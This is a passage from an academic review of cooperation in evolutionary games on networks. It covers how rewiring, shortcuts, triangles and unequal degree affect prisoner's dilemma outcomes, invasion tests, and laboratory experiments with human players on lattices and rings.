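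They first mapped outcomes on the intact ring. When the noise K is above about 0.15, the outcome jumps from full cooperation to full defection as the temptation b rises. Below that noise level, the two strategies coexist over a narrow range of b. At a given temptation, the outcome can change several times as noise increases. At b = 1.03, for example, defectors take over when K is below 0.079. At slightly higher noise the strategies coexist, then cooperators take over, and at high noise defectors take over again. As K approaches zero, cooperators cannot survive at any b above 1, even though the ring has overlapping triangles all the way round, and such triangles had sustained cooperation without noise on the kagome lattice.

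Vukov and colleagues attribute this to the ring being one-dimensional. Regions of cooperators and defectors alternate around the ring, and the boundaries between them cannot pass or avoid each other. Each boundary drifts in the direction the payoffs favour until it meets the next one and the region between them disappears. This continues until only one strategy is left.

When Vukov and colleagues added shortcuts equal to 2 per cent of the original links, which gave 8 per cent of players a fifth neighbour, cooperators and defectors coexisted at every noise level studied. The range of coexistence widened as they raised the share to 6 and 10 per cent. Above a share of about 4 per cent (with an uncertainty of 2 percentage points), cooperators also survived at some temptation values above 1 as noise approached zero. A few shortcuts were therefore enough for the ring's triangles to sustain cooperation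 at low noise, as triangles do on the kagome lattice.

Shortcuts widen coexistence, so some defectors persist where cooperators would have taken over the intact ring, and some cooperators persist where defectors would have taken over. Ren and colleagues found this pattern on either side of b = 1.04. The more plausible reading of their result is that shortcuts replace the ring's abrupt change with coexistence, while the loss of triangles gradually removes the advantage. At K = 0.08, where triangles matter, the balance is best for cooperation near p = 0.2. Ren and colleagues instead argue that cooperators fail on the ring because it is one-dimensional and on the random network because it resembles a well-mixed population. But cooperators dominated their ring below b = 1.04, and the earlier work on random regular graphs of degree 4 found that cooperators can survive there at temptations above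 1.

The study by Vilone and colleagues also adds links to a ring, but goes much further. Each pair of players not already linked receives a link with probability p, so the network runs from the intact ring at p = 0 to a population in which everyone meets everyone at p = 1. With 1,000 players and best-neighbour imitation, the result depended on the ring they started from:

| | Ring with two neighbours | Ring with four neighbours |
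|---|---|---|
| Cooperation level on the intact ring, b = 1.05 | 0.14 | 0.96 |
| Fewer added links than ring links | Hardly any gain | Some loss |
| More added links than ring links | Large gain | Recovery to a high level |
| Everyone linked to everyone | 0 | 0 |

On the ring with two neighbours, a defector always has a higher payoff than any cooperator next to it, so cooperators survive only in runs of at least three. A shortcut from a successful cooperator can convert a defector who would otherwise never change. On the ring with four neighbours, cooperators already win along the boundaries at this temptation, and a shortcut is more likely to expose one of them to a defector with a high payoff. Shortcuts therefore help whichever strategy was losing without them. The pattern was similar under the replicator rule, with fewer cooperators.

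Vilone and colleagues attribute the large gain to shortcuts and rule out clustering because the clustering coefficient in that range is close to p. But their explanation relies on hubs that spread cooperation once random links outnumber ring links. Adding links also raises the average degree, from 2 to 4 by the point where the gain begins.

The spread of degrees accounts well for where the gain ends, since cooperation collapses roughly where differences in the number of neighbours become too small to outweigh the temptation to defect. At b = 1.05, a defector earns 5 per cent more than a cooperator from each cooperating neighbour, and cooperation stayed high up to about p = 0.2, where players have about 200 neighbours with a standard deviation of 13, or 6 per cent. At b = 1.25, a defector earns 25 per cent more, and cooperation stayed high only up to about p = 0.02, where players have about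 22 neighbours with a standard deviation of 4.4, or 20 per cent. This part of the study is therefore evidence about unequal degree. The evidence about shortcuts comes from the small-world range, where cooperation rose or fell only slightly.

### Why the rewiring studies disagree

Each feature has a fairly consistent effect once the copying rule and noise level are fixed:

| Feature | Best-neighbour imitation | Fermi rule, K about 0.1 | Fermi rule, K about 1 |
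|---|---|---|---|
| Triangles | Help, clearly at degrees 6 and 8 | Help if they connect across the network | Little or no help |
| Shortcuts | Faster settling; little change in cooperation on an eight-neighbour lattice, some loss on a ring of degree 4 | On a ring, fewer cooperators at low b and more at higher b | Wider coexistence on a ring, though the test also made degrees unequal |
| Unequal degree, payoffs added up | Helps, up to a point | Helps | Not tested separately |

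Under weak selection, in contrast, neither triangles nor shortcuts affect the threshold if all degrees are equal.

Most of the results for best-neighbour imitation follow from the first column. Masuda and Aihara kept degrees equal, so rewiring broke triangles with no offsetting benefit, and cooperation fell without recovering. Abramson and Kuperman let degrees vary. On their ring of degree 4, the standard deviation of degree is about 0.6 at p = 0.1, where defectors were most numerous, and 1.4 at p = 1, where cooperation had returned to its original level. Vilone and colleagues saw the same loss and recovery on a ring of degree 4. Unequal degree is therefore the most likely reason why a fully random network supported more cooperation than a small world in Abramson and Kuperman's study but less in Masuda and Aihara's. The two studies also used different numbers of neighbours, and only Abramson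 and Kuperman included random flips, so the explanation still needs a direct test.

For the Fermi rule, the starting lattice matters as much as the noise. Hauert and Szabó rewired a square lattice that had no triangles to lose, and cooperation was highest on the random graph. Ren and colleagues rewired a ring full of triangles at almost the same noise level, and cooperation peaked at partial rewiring. Pereira and colleagues also started from a ring but set the noise to K = 1, where triangles hardly help, and found gains up to full randomness. Their networks also had unequal degrees, whereas Ren and colleagues found that when degrees are equal, more noise shrinks the range in which rewiring helps. Without a simulation at K = 1 that swaps links to keep degrees equal, it is unclear how much of Pereira and colleagues' gain came from shortcuts and how much from hubs.

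Overlapping groups help explain the losses in public goods games. Li and colleagues found that rewiring a square lattice eliminated cooperators under the Fermi rule with K = 0.1. The lattice has no triangles, but in a public goods game a player's four neighbours all share a pot, so they affect one another's payoffs as if they were linked. Rewiring can break up these groups.

Cameron and Cintrón-Arias's result remains hard to explain. Rewiring reduced cooperation even though their players added up payoffs on networks with unequal degrees, which should have favoured cooperators. One possible reason is that the study used the donation form of the game, in which a cooperating hub pays the cost once for each neighbour. Death-birth updating may also contribute, because a hub's own payoff does not protect it from being replaced. None of the studies discussed here compares the two forms of the game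 on the same rewired networks.

In *Evolutionary game selection creates cooperative environments*, Sadekar, Civilini and colleagues (2023) swapped links on a four-neighbour square lattice of 2,500 players who used the Fermi rule. When players seldom changed games, a very slightly rewired lattice reached full cooperation from any initial share of cooperators, while random regular networks did less well. Hauert and Szabó found the opposite ranking on the same kind of lattice. The obvious difference is that players in the 2023 model could copy a neighbour's payoffs as well as its strategy, and stag hunts spread widely, so the population was no longer playing a prisoner's dilemma. However, Roca and colleagues found that lattices have only a slight advantage over random graphs in the stag hunt at degree 4, much smaller than the one Sadekar and colleagues report.

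## Invasion tests: a few defectors among cooperators, and the reverse

Most of the simulations described so far start from a random mixture of cooperators and defectors, often half and half. An invasion test starts with nearly everyone using the same strategy and a few players using the other. Whether the few spread directly shows how well the common strategy resists them. Szabó and Fáth explain that, in biology, a strategy is evolutionarily stable if a rare mutant cannot successfully invade.

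As before, b is the temptation unless otherwise stated, and there is no self-play.

### Surviving a random start is not the same as resisting invasion

After a random start, cooperators have to form clusters while defectors exploit them. When a few defectors enter a cooperating population, the cooperators already have all the support they can get. The two tests can therefore give different results at the same temptation. On the eight-neighbour lattice with best-neighbour imitation, a 3 × 3 block of cooperators withstands surrounding defectors up to b = 8/3, but Segovia-Martin found almost no cooperators at b = 1.7 after a random start.

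Conversely, at b = 1.3 on the same lattice, cooperators do well after a random start, but a lone defector still converts all eight neighbours before its block shrinks again. The result of an invasion test therefore depends on whether success means that the invaders spread at all, keep spreading or take over completely.

Schweitzer and colleagues derived the conditions for a complete takeover on the four-neighbour lattice. Defectors are certain to take over if the lowest payoff to a defector at the border exceeds the highest payoff to a cooperator, which means b > 4 in the simplified game. For cooperators to be certain of taking over, a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour would need a higher payoff than a defector with four, or 1 > 4b. No temptation b above 1 satisfies this, so cooperators always stop advancing at some point.

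Running the test in both directions gives four possible outcomes:

| | Rare cooperators spread | Rare cooperators die out |
|---|---|---|
| Rare defectors spread | Coexistence | Defectors take over |
| Rare defectors die out | Cooperators take over | The strategy that starts out common wins |

A single random start cannot reveal the last case, because it leads to only one of the two possible endings. Starting with more cooperators also does not always lead to more cooperation. *Effect of Initial Fraction of Cooperators on Cooperative Behavior* reports the most cooperation on a four-neighbour lattice when about 15 per cent of players cooperated at the start. Most runs with fewer initial cooperators ended in full defection, while in runs with more, the two strategies always coexisted but with less cooperation.

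In *Evolution of interactions and cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2011) saw a similar pattern on a square lattice whose players gained new links during play. Cooperators took over at higher temptations when they started as 60 per cent of the population than when they started as 80 per cent. The researchers suggest that defectors thrive early on when there are many cooperators to exploit. Because players gained links, the result is weaker evidence about fixed networks.

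### Rare players under weak selection

Ohtsuki and Nowak, in *Evolutionary stability on graphs* (2008), worked out when a common strategy A resists a rare strategy B on a large network of degree k. Write a(AB) for the payoff of A against B. Under death-birth updating and weak selection, A resists if

(k² − 1)a(AA) + a(AB) > (k² − k − 1)a(BA) + (k + 1)a(BB).

In a simple picture behind the formula, scattered mutants soon form small groups, each of which behaves on average like a line of mutants. If the line is more likely to shrink than to grow at its tip, the common strategy resists invasion.

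In the donation form, the formula reduces to the familiar b/c > k, with b here the benefit, both for resisting defectors and for invading them. The simplified game is different. Cooperation resists rare defectors only if

b < (k² − 1)/(k² − k − 1),

which is 1.36 for four neighbours, 1.21 for six and 1.15 for eight. But rare cooperators can invade defectors at any b below k + 1, which covers the whole usual range from 1 to 2. Above the first limit, each strategy can invade the other, and they coexist. Cooperators find it so easy to invade because S = 0, so cooperating with a defector costs nothing.

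Ohtsuki and Nowak tested the formula by switching 100 randomly chosen players out of 10,000 to the rare strategy, then counting how many players used it after each had had an average of five chances to update. They repeated this 10,000 times for each setting. The results matched the formula on random regular graphs with three to six neighbours per player. On lattices, the match was very good with three neighbours, fairly good with four and poor with six, where the network has many triangles.

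Random regular graphs and lattices of degree 6 therefore respond differently to the same invaders, even under weak selection. This does not contradict the exact result that rewiring leaves the donation-game threshold unchanged, because the games Ohtsuki and Nowak simulated were not prisoner's dilemmas, and their payoffs do not split into a separate cost and benefit as donation-game payoffs do. The simplified game's payoffs do not split this way either, so triangles could affect invasion there too.

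### A cluster of cooperators among defectors

Langer, Nowak and Hauert (2008), in *Spatial Invasion of Cooperation*, studied how a few cooperators invade a population of defectors. In successful invasions, cooperators and defectors first reached a local balance, and this mixture then spread outwards at a uniform rate. The proportions behind the advancing front were a good estimate of the final proportions in the whole population, so the final level of cooperation depends little on how a successful invasion began.

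In *Invasion and expansion of cooperators in lattice populations*, Fu, Nowak and Hauert (2010) placed a square of cooperators in the middle of an eight-neighbour lattice of defectors and measured the chance that cooperators would reach the edge, which they counted as a successful invasion. They used the donation form, so b is the benefit in the rest of this discussion of clusters. Players updated one at a time by the replicator rule, and the Fermi rule gave similar results.

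All invasions failed when the cost-to-benefit ratio c/b was above about 0.15, so cooperators needed a b/c of at least about 6.7. This is close to the 6.5 that Hauert and Szabó found for survival on the eight-neighbour lattice with a related copying rule, but well above the 4 that a straight front requires under best-neighbour imitation. Fu and colleagues tried initial squares with sides of 3, 5 and 15 cells, with 1,000 runs for each setting. Below the threshold, large squares succeeded almost every time, but small ones often failed as c/b approached it.

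The payoffs around a 3 × 3 square of cooperators show why small clusters have trouble surviving. The outside defector with the highest payoff touches three cooperators and earns 3b. A cooperator in the middle of a side earns 5b − 8c, which exceeds that defector's payoff by 2b − 8c. A corner cooperator earns 3b − 8c, which is 8c less than the defector. As b/c falls with c fixed, the lead at the sides shrinks but the deficit at the corners stays the same. The lead and the deficit are equal at b/c = 8. In a larger square, corners make up a smaller part of the boundary, and the cluster can lose a few cells without breaking up.

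Fu and colleagues state that cooperators need a cluster of about 60 to survive near the threshold. They took this figure from the average cluster size, weighted toward larger clusters, in settled populations that began with 225 cooperators, so it is not the smallest starting group that can succeed. In one of their examples, with c/b = 0.14, a group of 25 cooperators spread to the edge of the lattice. A small group can get through the early stage by luck, but it has to grow to survive.

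The shape of the expanding population also depends on the payoffs. When c/b was below 0.06, cooperators formed one large cluster with strips of defectors inside. At higher ratios, defectors split the cluster into separate, compact groups. In every settled population, more than three quarters of the average cooperator's neighbours also cooperated. In a solid 3 × 3 square of cooperators, the average is only 56 per cent, and a square needs sides of at least six cells to exceed 75 per cent.

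In the snowdrift game, by contrast, a lone cooperator can survive among defectors, and the size of the initial cluster made no difference. Cooperators formed thin, branching groups. They therefore need a compact starting group only in the prisoner's dilemma, where they must earn most of their payoff from each other.

*Local interactions promote cooperation in cooperator-defector systems* (Lanchier, 2018) gives a related mathematical result for a lattice model in which individuals die and give birth, and cooperators reproduce faster when other cooperators are nearby. If cooperation is strong enough, cooperators win from any starting density, whereas without space they lose if they start too rare. Because defectors in the model gain nothing from cooperators, the result shows that space helps a rare group get started, but not that the group can withstand exploitation.

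### What happens at the end of a shortcut

Once the local balance is established, the number of cooperators on a lattice grows with the square of time, because their front advances at constant speed in two dimensions. Shortcuts can let either strategy spread faster than this. On an eight-neighbour lattice of 100 × 100 cells with joined edges, a strategy that starts in one cell and spreads one cell per round in every direction takes 50 rounds to reach the farthest cells. With 100 added shortcuts, one cell in 50 has a shortcut on average. After three rounds, the strategy occupies a block of 49 cells that probably contains about one shortcut, through which it could reach a distant region in the next round.

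Whether it does so depends on payoffs, with b again the temptation. When a shortcut links a cooperator deep inside a cooperating region to a defector surrounded by other defectors, the cooperator earns 8 from its local neighbours. None of the defector's neighbours earns more, so the defector copies the cooperator under best-neighbour imitation. The cooperator does not switch, because the defector earns only b, through the shortcut itself, while the cooperator has neighbours who earn 8. Defection crosses most easily when defectors are still rare, since a lone defector among cooperators earns 9b if it also has a shortcut to a cooperator.

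The advantage reverses when a strategy first arrives through a shortcut. The figures below are for b = 1.2, just after one player has copied the strategy at the other end of a shortcut. The last two columns use the Fermi rule with K = 0.1.

| New arrival | Its payoff | Payoff of its local neighbours | Chance that it switches back at its next revision | Neighbours converted per round, on average |
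|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defector among cooperators | 9.6 | 7 | Almost 0 | 1 |
| Cooperator among defectors | 1 | 1.2 | 0.78 | 0.12 |

The defector needs no supporting neighbours because it earns its payoff from the cooperators already there. The cooperator's only cooperating partner is at the other end of the shortcut, and its eight new neighbours are defectors that each earn more than it does by exploiting it. Under best-neighbour imitation, the cooperator goes on cooperating because it can still copy its successful partner, but none of the defectors copy it. In the donation form, it earns even less because cooperating with each of the eight defectors lowers its payoff.

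Cooperation thus spreads through a shortcut one player at a time, but cooperators need a group to invade. Self-play can remove this obstacle, as it does in Masuda and Aihara's model. Unequal degree may also help cooperators overcome it. *Hierarchical invasion of cooperation in complex networks* (2017) found that cooperation invades random networks by spreading from players with many neighbours to players with few, so the position of the first cooperators strongly affects the outcome.

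### A collapse set off by one influential player

Kim, Trusina and colleagues, in *Dynamic instabilities induced by asymmetric influence* (2002), tested how a mostly cooperative small-world network responds when one defector influences unusually many players. They used an eight-neighbour square lattice of 32 × 32 players and added up to about 100 shortcuts without removing any links, so all the lattice's triangles remained.

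Besides its ordinary links, one randomly chosen influential player had one-way links to about 205 others, a fifth of the population. These followers could see its payoff and copy its strategy, but it could not see theirs. Players copied their highest-scoring neighbour, comparing average payoffs per neighbour instead of totals. In each round, about one player received a random strategy, which kept the population from getting stuck in a repeating cycle.

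At b = 1.3, about 76 per cent of players cooperated. Without an influential player, this level fluctuated only slightly. With one, cooperation repeatedly collapsed and recovered. Kim and colleagues followed one collapse step by step:

1. The influential player was a defector with five cooperating neighbours. Its average payoff was 5b/8, or 0.81, less than the 1 earned by a cooperator whose neighbours all cooperate.
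2. Two more of its neighbours became cooperators. Its payoff rose to 7b/8, or 1.14, and no cooperator could match it.
3. Its neighbours and followers copied it, so defectors appeared all over the lattice at once.
4. Players around the followers then copied them too.

When a fifth of the players are followers, about 87 per cent of all players either are followers or have one next to them on the lattice, so two rounds of copying can reach nearly everyone. The defector's high payoff triggers the collapse, rather than its switch to defection. Collapses occurred in much the same way when Kim and colleagues made the influential player defect permanently.

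Recovery was slower than the collapse but still fast. The gap between the current and the usual cooperation level shrank by a factor of about 2.7 every 4.4 rounds. Cooperators can probably recover because small blocks of defectors shrink again at this temptation value. With random updating, collapses were rarer and less severe.

Shortcuts made collapses more frequent. The waiting times between collapses had a short scale of about 8 rounds, which shortcuts hardly changed, and a long one:

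| Shortcuts | Long waiting-time scale |
|---|---|
| None | 1,945 rounds |
| About 100 | 993 rounds |

Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to generally faster changes, which surround the influential defector with cooperators more often. If they are right, shortcuts double the number of opportunities for a collapse but do not change what happens during a collapse.

The effect of shortcuts on recovery depended on the temptation, b. More shortcuts slowed recovery at b = 1.3 but sped it up at b = 1.45, where about 60 per cent of players usually cooperated. (The graph's caption reverses these directions, but the main text and conclusion both support them.) Kim and colleagues explain that when cooperators are common, a shortcut is more likely to expose a cooperator to a defector. This explanation is incomplete, because it holds for shortcuts that start at a defector but not for those between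 two random players. A random shortcut joins a cooperator to a defector in 48 per cent of cases at b = 1.45 and only 36 per cent at b = 1.3, where cooperators are more common.

### How well simulations support the asymmetry

The collapses of cooperation reported by Kim and colleagues confirm that single defectors can appear far apart in a cooperating population and spread on their own. However, these defectors arose mainly through one player's 205 one-way links, which are far more concentrated than ordinary shortcuts. Random shortcuts only changed how often collapses happened and how long recovery took.

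Masuda and Aihara's runs that began with 98 per cent cooperators come closer to an ordinary invasion test, but the rewiring that lowered cooperation in those runs also broke up triangles. When Roca and colleagues kept nearly all the triangles, shortcuts made little difference in runs that started from a random mix of strategies. So defectors that invade more easily do not necessarily hold a larger share of the population in the long run.

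The part of the argument about cooperators has less support. Masuda and Aihara's runs from small clusters of cooperators included self-play, which helped each new cooperator. The payoffs imply that without self-play, a lone cooperator stalls at the far end of a shortcut, but we can only guess how much this slows an invasion. Repeating Fu and colleagues' experiment on lattices with a few added shortcuts would measure the slowdown.

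## Laboratory experiments with people on lattices and other networks

The simulations assume that players copy neighbours who earn more. Researchers have tested this assumption by giving people places on a network and letting them play for money. In most of these experiments, everyone decides at the same time, and each person makes a single choice to cooperate or defect that applies to all their neighbours. People then see what their neighbours did and often how much those neighbours earned. Unlike the players in most of the models, they can remember earlier rounds.

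Some experiments compare fixed neighbours with neighbours who change every round, while others compare different networks whose neighbours stay fixed. Only the second design can isolate the effect of triangles or shortcuts, because reshuffling people also takes away their lasting partners.

### Groups of 16 on a square lattice

*Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment with 400 biology students at three German universities. The students played in 25 groups of 16, each on a 4 × 4 square lattice with opposite edges joined, so everyone had four neighbours. In 15 groups, the neighbours stayed the same for all 25 rounds. In the other ten, everyone moved to a random place before each round. The payoffs per neighbour were T = €0.40, R = €0.30, P = €0.10 and S = 0, giving a benefit-to-cost ratio b/c of 3. After each round, players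 saw their neighbours' choices and earnings.

Cooperation started at 70 per cent with fixed neighbours and 71 per cent with changing ones, then declined similarly in both conditions. No stable clusters of cooperators formed.

Under best-neighbour imitation, cooperators should advance along a straight front, because a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours earns €0.90 and the defector facing it earns €0.70. But at first 38 per cent of choices did not fit this rule, and the share fell only slowly. Even when all four neighbours had made the same choice as they had, cooperators switched to defection 28 per cent of the time (based on only 45 cases) and defectors switched to cooperation 25 per cent of the time (based on 1,400). In a group of 16 cooperators, a rate of 28 per cent would produce four or five defectors in the next round. When Traulsen and colleagues added this much random choice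 to best-neighbour imitation in a simulation, fixed and changing neighbours gave almost the same cooperation level.

Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, reanalysed the data to see whether people decided differently when their neighbours were fixed. They found no significant difference in how people chose, how often each person cooperated or how much they earned. Median earnings were €15.40 with fixed neighbours and €15.00 with changing ones. Only 11 of the 400 people always defected, and nobody always cooperated.

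However, people in the groups with changing neighbours still met some of the same people again. With 16 people in a group, a neighbour from one round had a 4 in 15 chance of being a neighbour in the next, so on average about one of the four stayed the same. This treatment was therefore closer to the one with fixed neighbours than a large well-mixed population would be.

### Lattices of 169 and 625 people

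Because a 4 × 4 lattice has little room for clusters, Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, placed 169 students in Madrid on a 13 × 13 lattice with eight neighbours each. A cooperator earned 7 cents from each cooperating neighbour, a defector earned 10, and nobody earned anything from a defector. This is the simplified game with a temptation of 10/7, or about 1.43. More than 80 per cent of players cooperated near that temptation in Segovia-Martin's simulations of best-neighbour imitation on an eight-neighbour lattice.

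The students saw their neighbours' choices and earnings and played in three stages:

| Stage | Rounds | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed neighbours | 47 | Above 50% at first, levelling off after about 25 rounds |
| New neighbours every round | 60 | About 20% throughout |
| Fixed neighbours, in new places | 58 | 32% at first, then a similar low level |

Cooperation rose briefly when neighbours became fixed again, which suggests that some people thought it was worth trying to cooperate with lasting partners. The lattice had little effect on where cooperation eventually settled.

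Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues used the same payoff ratios with 1,229 high-school students in Aragón, Spain (*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, 2012). They placed 625 students on a 25 × 25 lattice with four neighbours each and 604 on a network where the number of neighbours ranged from 2 to 16. Both groups played 51 rounds with fixed neighbours and then 59 with changing ones. Cooperation followed nearly identical curves on the two networks, falling quickly from about 60 per cent to 40 per cent and then slowly to about 30 per cent.

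Simulations had suggested that unequal degrees should help cooperators. However, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues showed people their neighbours' earnings per link, not in total, so people who copied high earners would have had little reason to favour well-connected players. In Fu, Liu and Wang's simulations, the number of hubs hardly mattered when players compared average earnings. The experiment shows that unequal degree does not raise cooperation by itself, but it is a weaker test of the mechanism in the simulations.

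In both Spanish experiments, participants played the reshuffled rounds after they had already seen cooperation decline. That may be why they cooperated so little at the start of those rounds, whereas the German groups with changing neighbours, who had no such experience, began at 71 per cent cooperation.

### Neighbours' choices and one's own last move

In Madrid, most people followed a pattern that Grujić and colleagues call moody conditional cooperation. Someone who had just cooperated was more likely to cooperate again if many neighbours had also cooperated. In the third stage, the chance was above one half if at least three of the eight neighbours had cooperated. Someone who had just defected was unlikely to cooperate, and slightly less likely if more neighbours had cooperated.

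Of the 169 students, 125 fitted this pattern in the first stage and 91 in the third. The number who always or nearly always defected rose from 41 to 69. Only three students always or nearly always cooperated in the first stage, and nine did in the third.

More than 70 per cent of choices in Madrid matched the choice of the highest earner nearby. This could happen without imitation, because the highest earner is usually a defector, so anyone who defects for any reason appears to be copying. Grujić and colleagues tested this by shuffling people's places on the lattice a thousand times, keeping each person's sequence of choices. The shuffled data matched best-neighbour imitation about as well as the real data did. A similar test of the German data found slightly more imitation than chance would produce. In Aragón, differences in earnings per link did not predict whether people would cooperate.

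The German students showed the moody pattern whether or not their neighbours changed. In Madrid, the conditional cooperators stopped rewarding cooperation when neighbours changed every round. The larger groups in Madrid may be one reason. A neighbour there had about a 5 per cent chance of being a neighbour again in the next round, compared with 27 per cent in Germany, so returning a favour made more sense in the German groups.

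A short calculation shows why this behaviour leaves little for the network to do. Let x be the share of a person's neighbours who cooperated. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that someone who has just cooperated does so again with probability 0.35 + 0.45x, and someone who has just defected cooperates with probability 0.20 − 0.10x. If cooperators are scattered at random, x equals the overall cooperation level c on average, and the level in the next round is

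c(0.35 + 0.45c) + (1 − c)(0.20 − 0.10c).

The cooperation level settles at about 0.25 from any starting point. The formula doesn't include the number of neighbours, the clustering coefficient or the path length, so the network can only matter if cooperators have a higher share of cooperating neighbours than defectors do. Even a difference of 20 percentage points raises the cooperation level only to 0.28 on a network where everyone has the same number of neighbours.

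*Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) reports, from both calculation and simulation, that cooperation falls to a low but nonzero level on any network when players respond only to what their neighbours do. That level depends on the proportions of each type of player. The network affects the distribution of earnings and, slightly, the early rounds.

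Moody players also prevent clusters of cooperators from growing. Under best-neighbour imitation, a defector at the edge of a cluster copies a cooperator with a high payoff, but a moody defector with many cooperating neighbours is, if anything, more likely to keep defecting.

People take some account of their neighbours' earnings. In *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) recruited 144 people, mostly students in Brussels, to play 50 rounds on 4 × 4 lattices with fixed neighbours. The payoffs were T = 6, R = 5, P = 1 and S = 0 points per neighbour. Five groups saw their neighbours' choices and earnings, and four saw only the choices. People who could see that a neighbour had earned much more were more likely to switch strategies. Grujić and Lenaerts take this as evidence of imitation, though they acknowledge that an emotional reaction to unequal earnings could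 produce the same behaviour.

This sensitivity to earnings did not help cooperators, because defectors earned more. In both treatments, cooperation fell from about 50 per cent to between 30 and 40 per cent.

### Small worlds and clustered networks

*Coordination and cooperation in local, random and small world networks* (Cassar, 2007) compared cooperation on a ring, a small world made by rewiring a few of the ring's links, and a random network. In each of 11 sessions, 18 people with an average of four neighbours each played 80 rounds. The payoffs corresponded to a b/c of 4, and people did not see what their neighbours earned. Cooperation was hard to sustain on all three networks and lowest on the small world.

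This resembles Abramson and Kuperman's simulations, in which a slightly rewired ring of degree 4 had fewer cooperators than either the intact ring or the random network. But the evidence is weak. Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, point out that adding up choices over 80 rounds exaggerates the significance of the differences, since a group that starts with more cooperation tends to keep its lead. Cassar also found effects of clustering and path length on individual choices, but these disappeared when the analysis allowed for differences between sessions. (Suri and Watts's introduction wrongly has Cassar finding more cooperation on small worlds, but their later discussion gives the result correctly.)

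Suri and Watts add that the differences between networks were already present in the first 20 rounds and so had nothing to do with the networks. This conclusion is too strong, because only first-round choices are independent of the network, and 20 rounds is twice the length of Suri and Watts's own games.

In those games, 24 people each had five neighbours. In each of ten rounds, they chose how much of 10 points to put into a common pot. They saw their neighbours' contributions but not their earnings. Suri and Watts recruited them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and compared five networks:

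| Network | Clustering coefficient C | Path length L | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate groups of six, all linked | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4 |
| Two pairs of such groups | 0.80 | 1.81 | 3 |
| The four groups joined in a ring | 0.60 | 2.54 | 8 |
| Small world | 0.41 | 2.23 | 4 |
| Random regular graph | 0.09 | 2.01 | 4 |

Contributions fell over time on all five, with no significant difference between networks in any round.

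Suri and Watts added four computer players that always contributed either everything or nothing. People next to a computer player that contributed everything gave more, and people next to one that contributed nothing gave less. The effect was no larger on highly clustered networks. Two people who were linked to each other and to the same computer player contributed more similar amounts, but this could mean that both gave more or both gave less, so these triangles did not raise the average contribution.

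Generosity also did not spread beyond direct neighbours. When Suri and Watts placed the generous computer players in adjacent pairs, people two links away contributed no more than they had in games without computer players. People with two generous computer neighbours contributed less than people with one, perhaps because so much generosity tempted them to free-ride.

Neither experiment provides much evidence about shortcuts, because rewiring could hardly shorten the paths between players. The average path was only 2.6 links in Cassar's intact ring and 2.0 to 2.5 links in Suri and Watts's connected networks.

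### Rings on which cooperation lasted

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, argued that earlier experiments had failed because their payoffs were too unfavourable to cooperation for the number of neighbours. They used ring networks to test the b/c > k rule from weak-selection theory. A cooperator paid 10 points per neighbour, and each neighbour received 20, 40 or 60. Participants saw their neighbours' choices and earnings.

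The first experiment took place in a laboratory at Yale, with 109 students in groups of about eight. Each person had two neighbours, b/c was 6, and the game lasted 50 rounds. Cooperation stayed high in the seven groups with fixed places but fell in the six groups whose places changed every round.

For the second experiment, Rand and colleagues recruited 1,163 people online to play 15 rounds in groups of about 24. They combined two, four or six neighbours (k) with a b/c of 2, 4 or 6, and ran four groups for each of the nine combinations. Cooperation stabilized in the second half of the game when b/c was greater than k, but kept falling when b/c was equal to k or below it. In another 12 groups, b/c exceeded k but people changed places every round, and cooperation fell. Han, Battu and colleagues later repeated both experiments with AI agents in *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation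 among large language model agents* (2025).

Clusters of cooperators formed only when b/c was greater than k. In those games, cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated switched to defection 5 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent in the less favourable games and 28 per cent in the German experiment. The frequent switching in the earlier experiments may therefore have been partly a response to unfavourable payoffs rather than a fixed feature of human behaviour.

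Cooperation can last on changing networks as well as fixed ones. In *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) found that cooperation lasted when people could change their links often, because they dropped defectors and linked to cooperators.

### Why the results differ

Rand and colleagues compare b/c with k, but Chen's exact condition for finite networks is stricter in small groups. The table applies Chen's condition to each experiment. For games not in the donation form, the b/c column gives the equivalent ratio that Rand and colleagues use. Chen's condition assumes that every player has the same number of neighbors, so among Cassar's networks it applies only to the ring.

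| Experiment | k | People per network | b/c | b/c required | Did cooperation last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassar, ring | 4 | 18 | 4 | 6.4 | Hard to sustain |
| Traulsen and colleagues | 4 | 16 | 3 | 7.0 | No |
| Grujić and colleagues, Madrid | 8 | 169 | 5.7 | 8.7 | No, fell to about 20% |
| Suri and Watts | 5 | 24 | 2.7 | 7.9 | No |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 4 | 625 | 5.7 | 4.0 | No, fell to about 30% |
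| Grujić and Lenaerts | 4 | 16 | 5 | 7.0 | No, 30–40% |
| Rand and colleagues, Yale | 2 | about 8 | 6 | 2.9 | Yes |
| Rand and colleagues, online | 2 | about 24 | 4 and 6 | 2.2 | Yes |
| Rand and colleagues, online | 4 | about 24 | 6 | 5.5 | Yes |

Grujić and Lenaerts chose a b/c of 5 so that it would exceed their four neighbours, and they treat the decline in cooperation as evidence against the rule. But with only 16 players the exact condition requires a b/c above 7, so their result does not contradict it. Random switching makes the condition harder to meet as well. Rand and colleagues calculate that, with four neighbours and a switching rate of 5 per cent, b/c must exceed 4.99. (Grujić and Lenaerts also cite a 2018 experiment on punishment, by Xuelong Li, Marko Jusup and others, as confirming the rule.)

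The large lattice in Aragón is the clearest exception in the table. Rand and colleagues respond that it was a single run and that high-school students may experiment more than older players. Both points are reasonable, but they were made after the result was known, and nobody has tested them by repeating the experiment with adults. Rand and colleagues mention another exception, an experiment by Oliver Kirchkamp and Rosemarie Nagel with a b/c of 5 and four neighbours. Its players did not know the payoffs and may have switched choices often to learn them.

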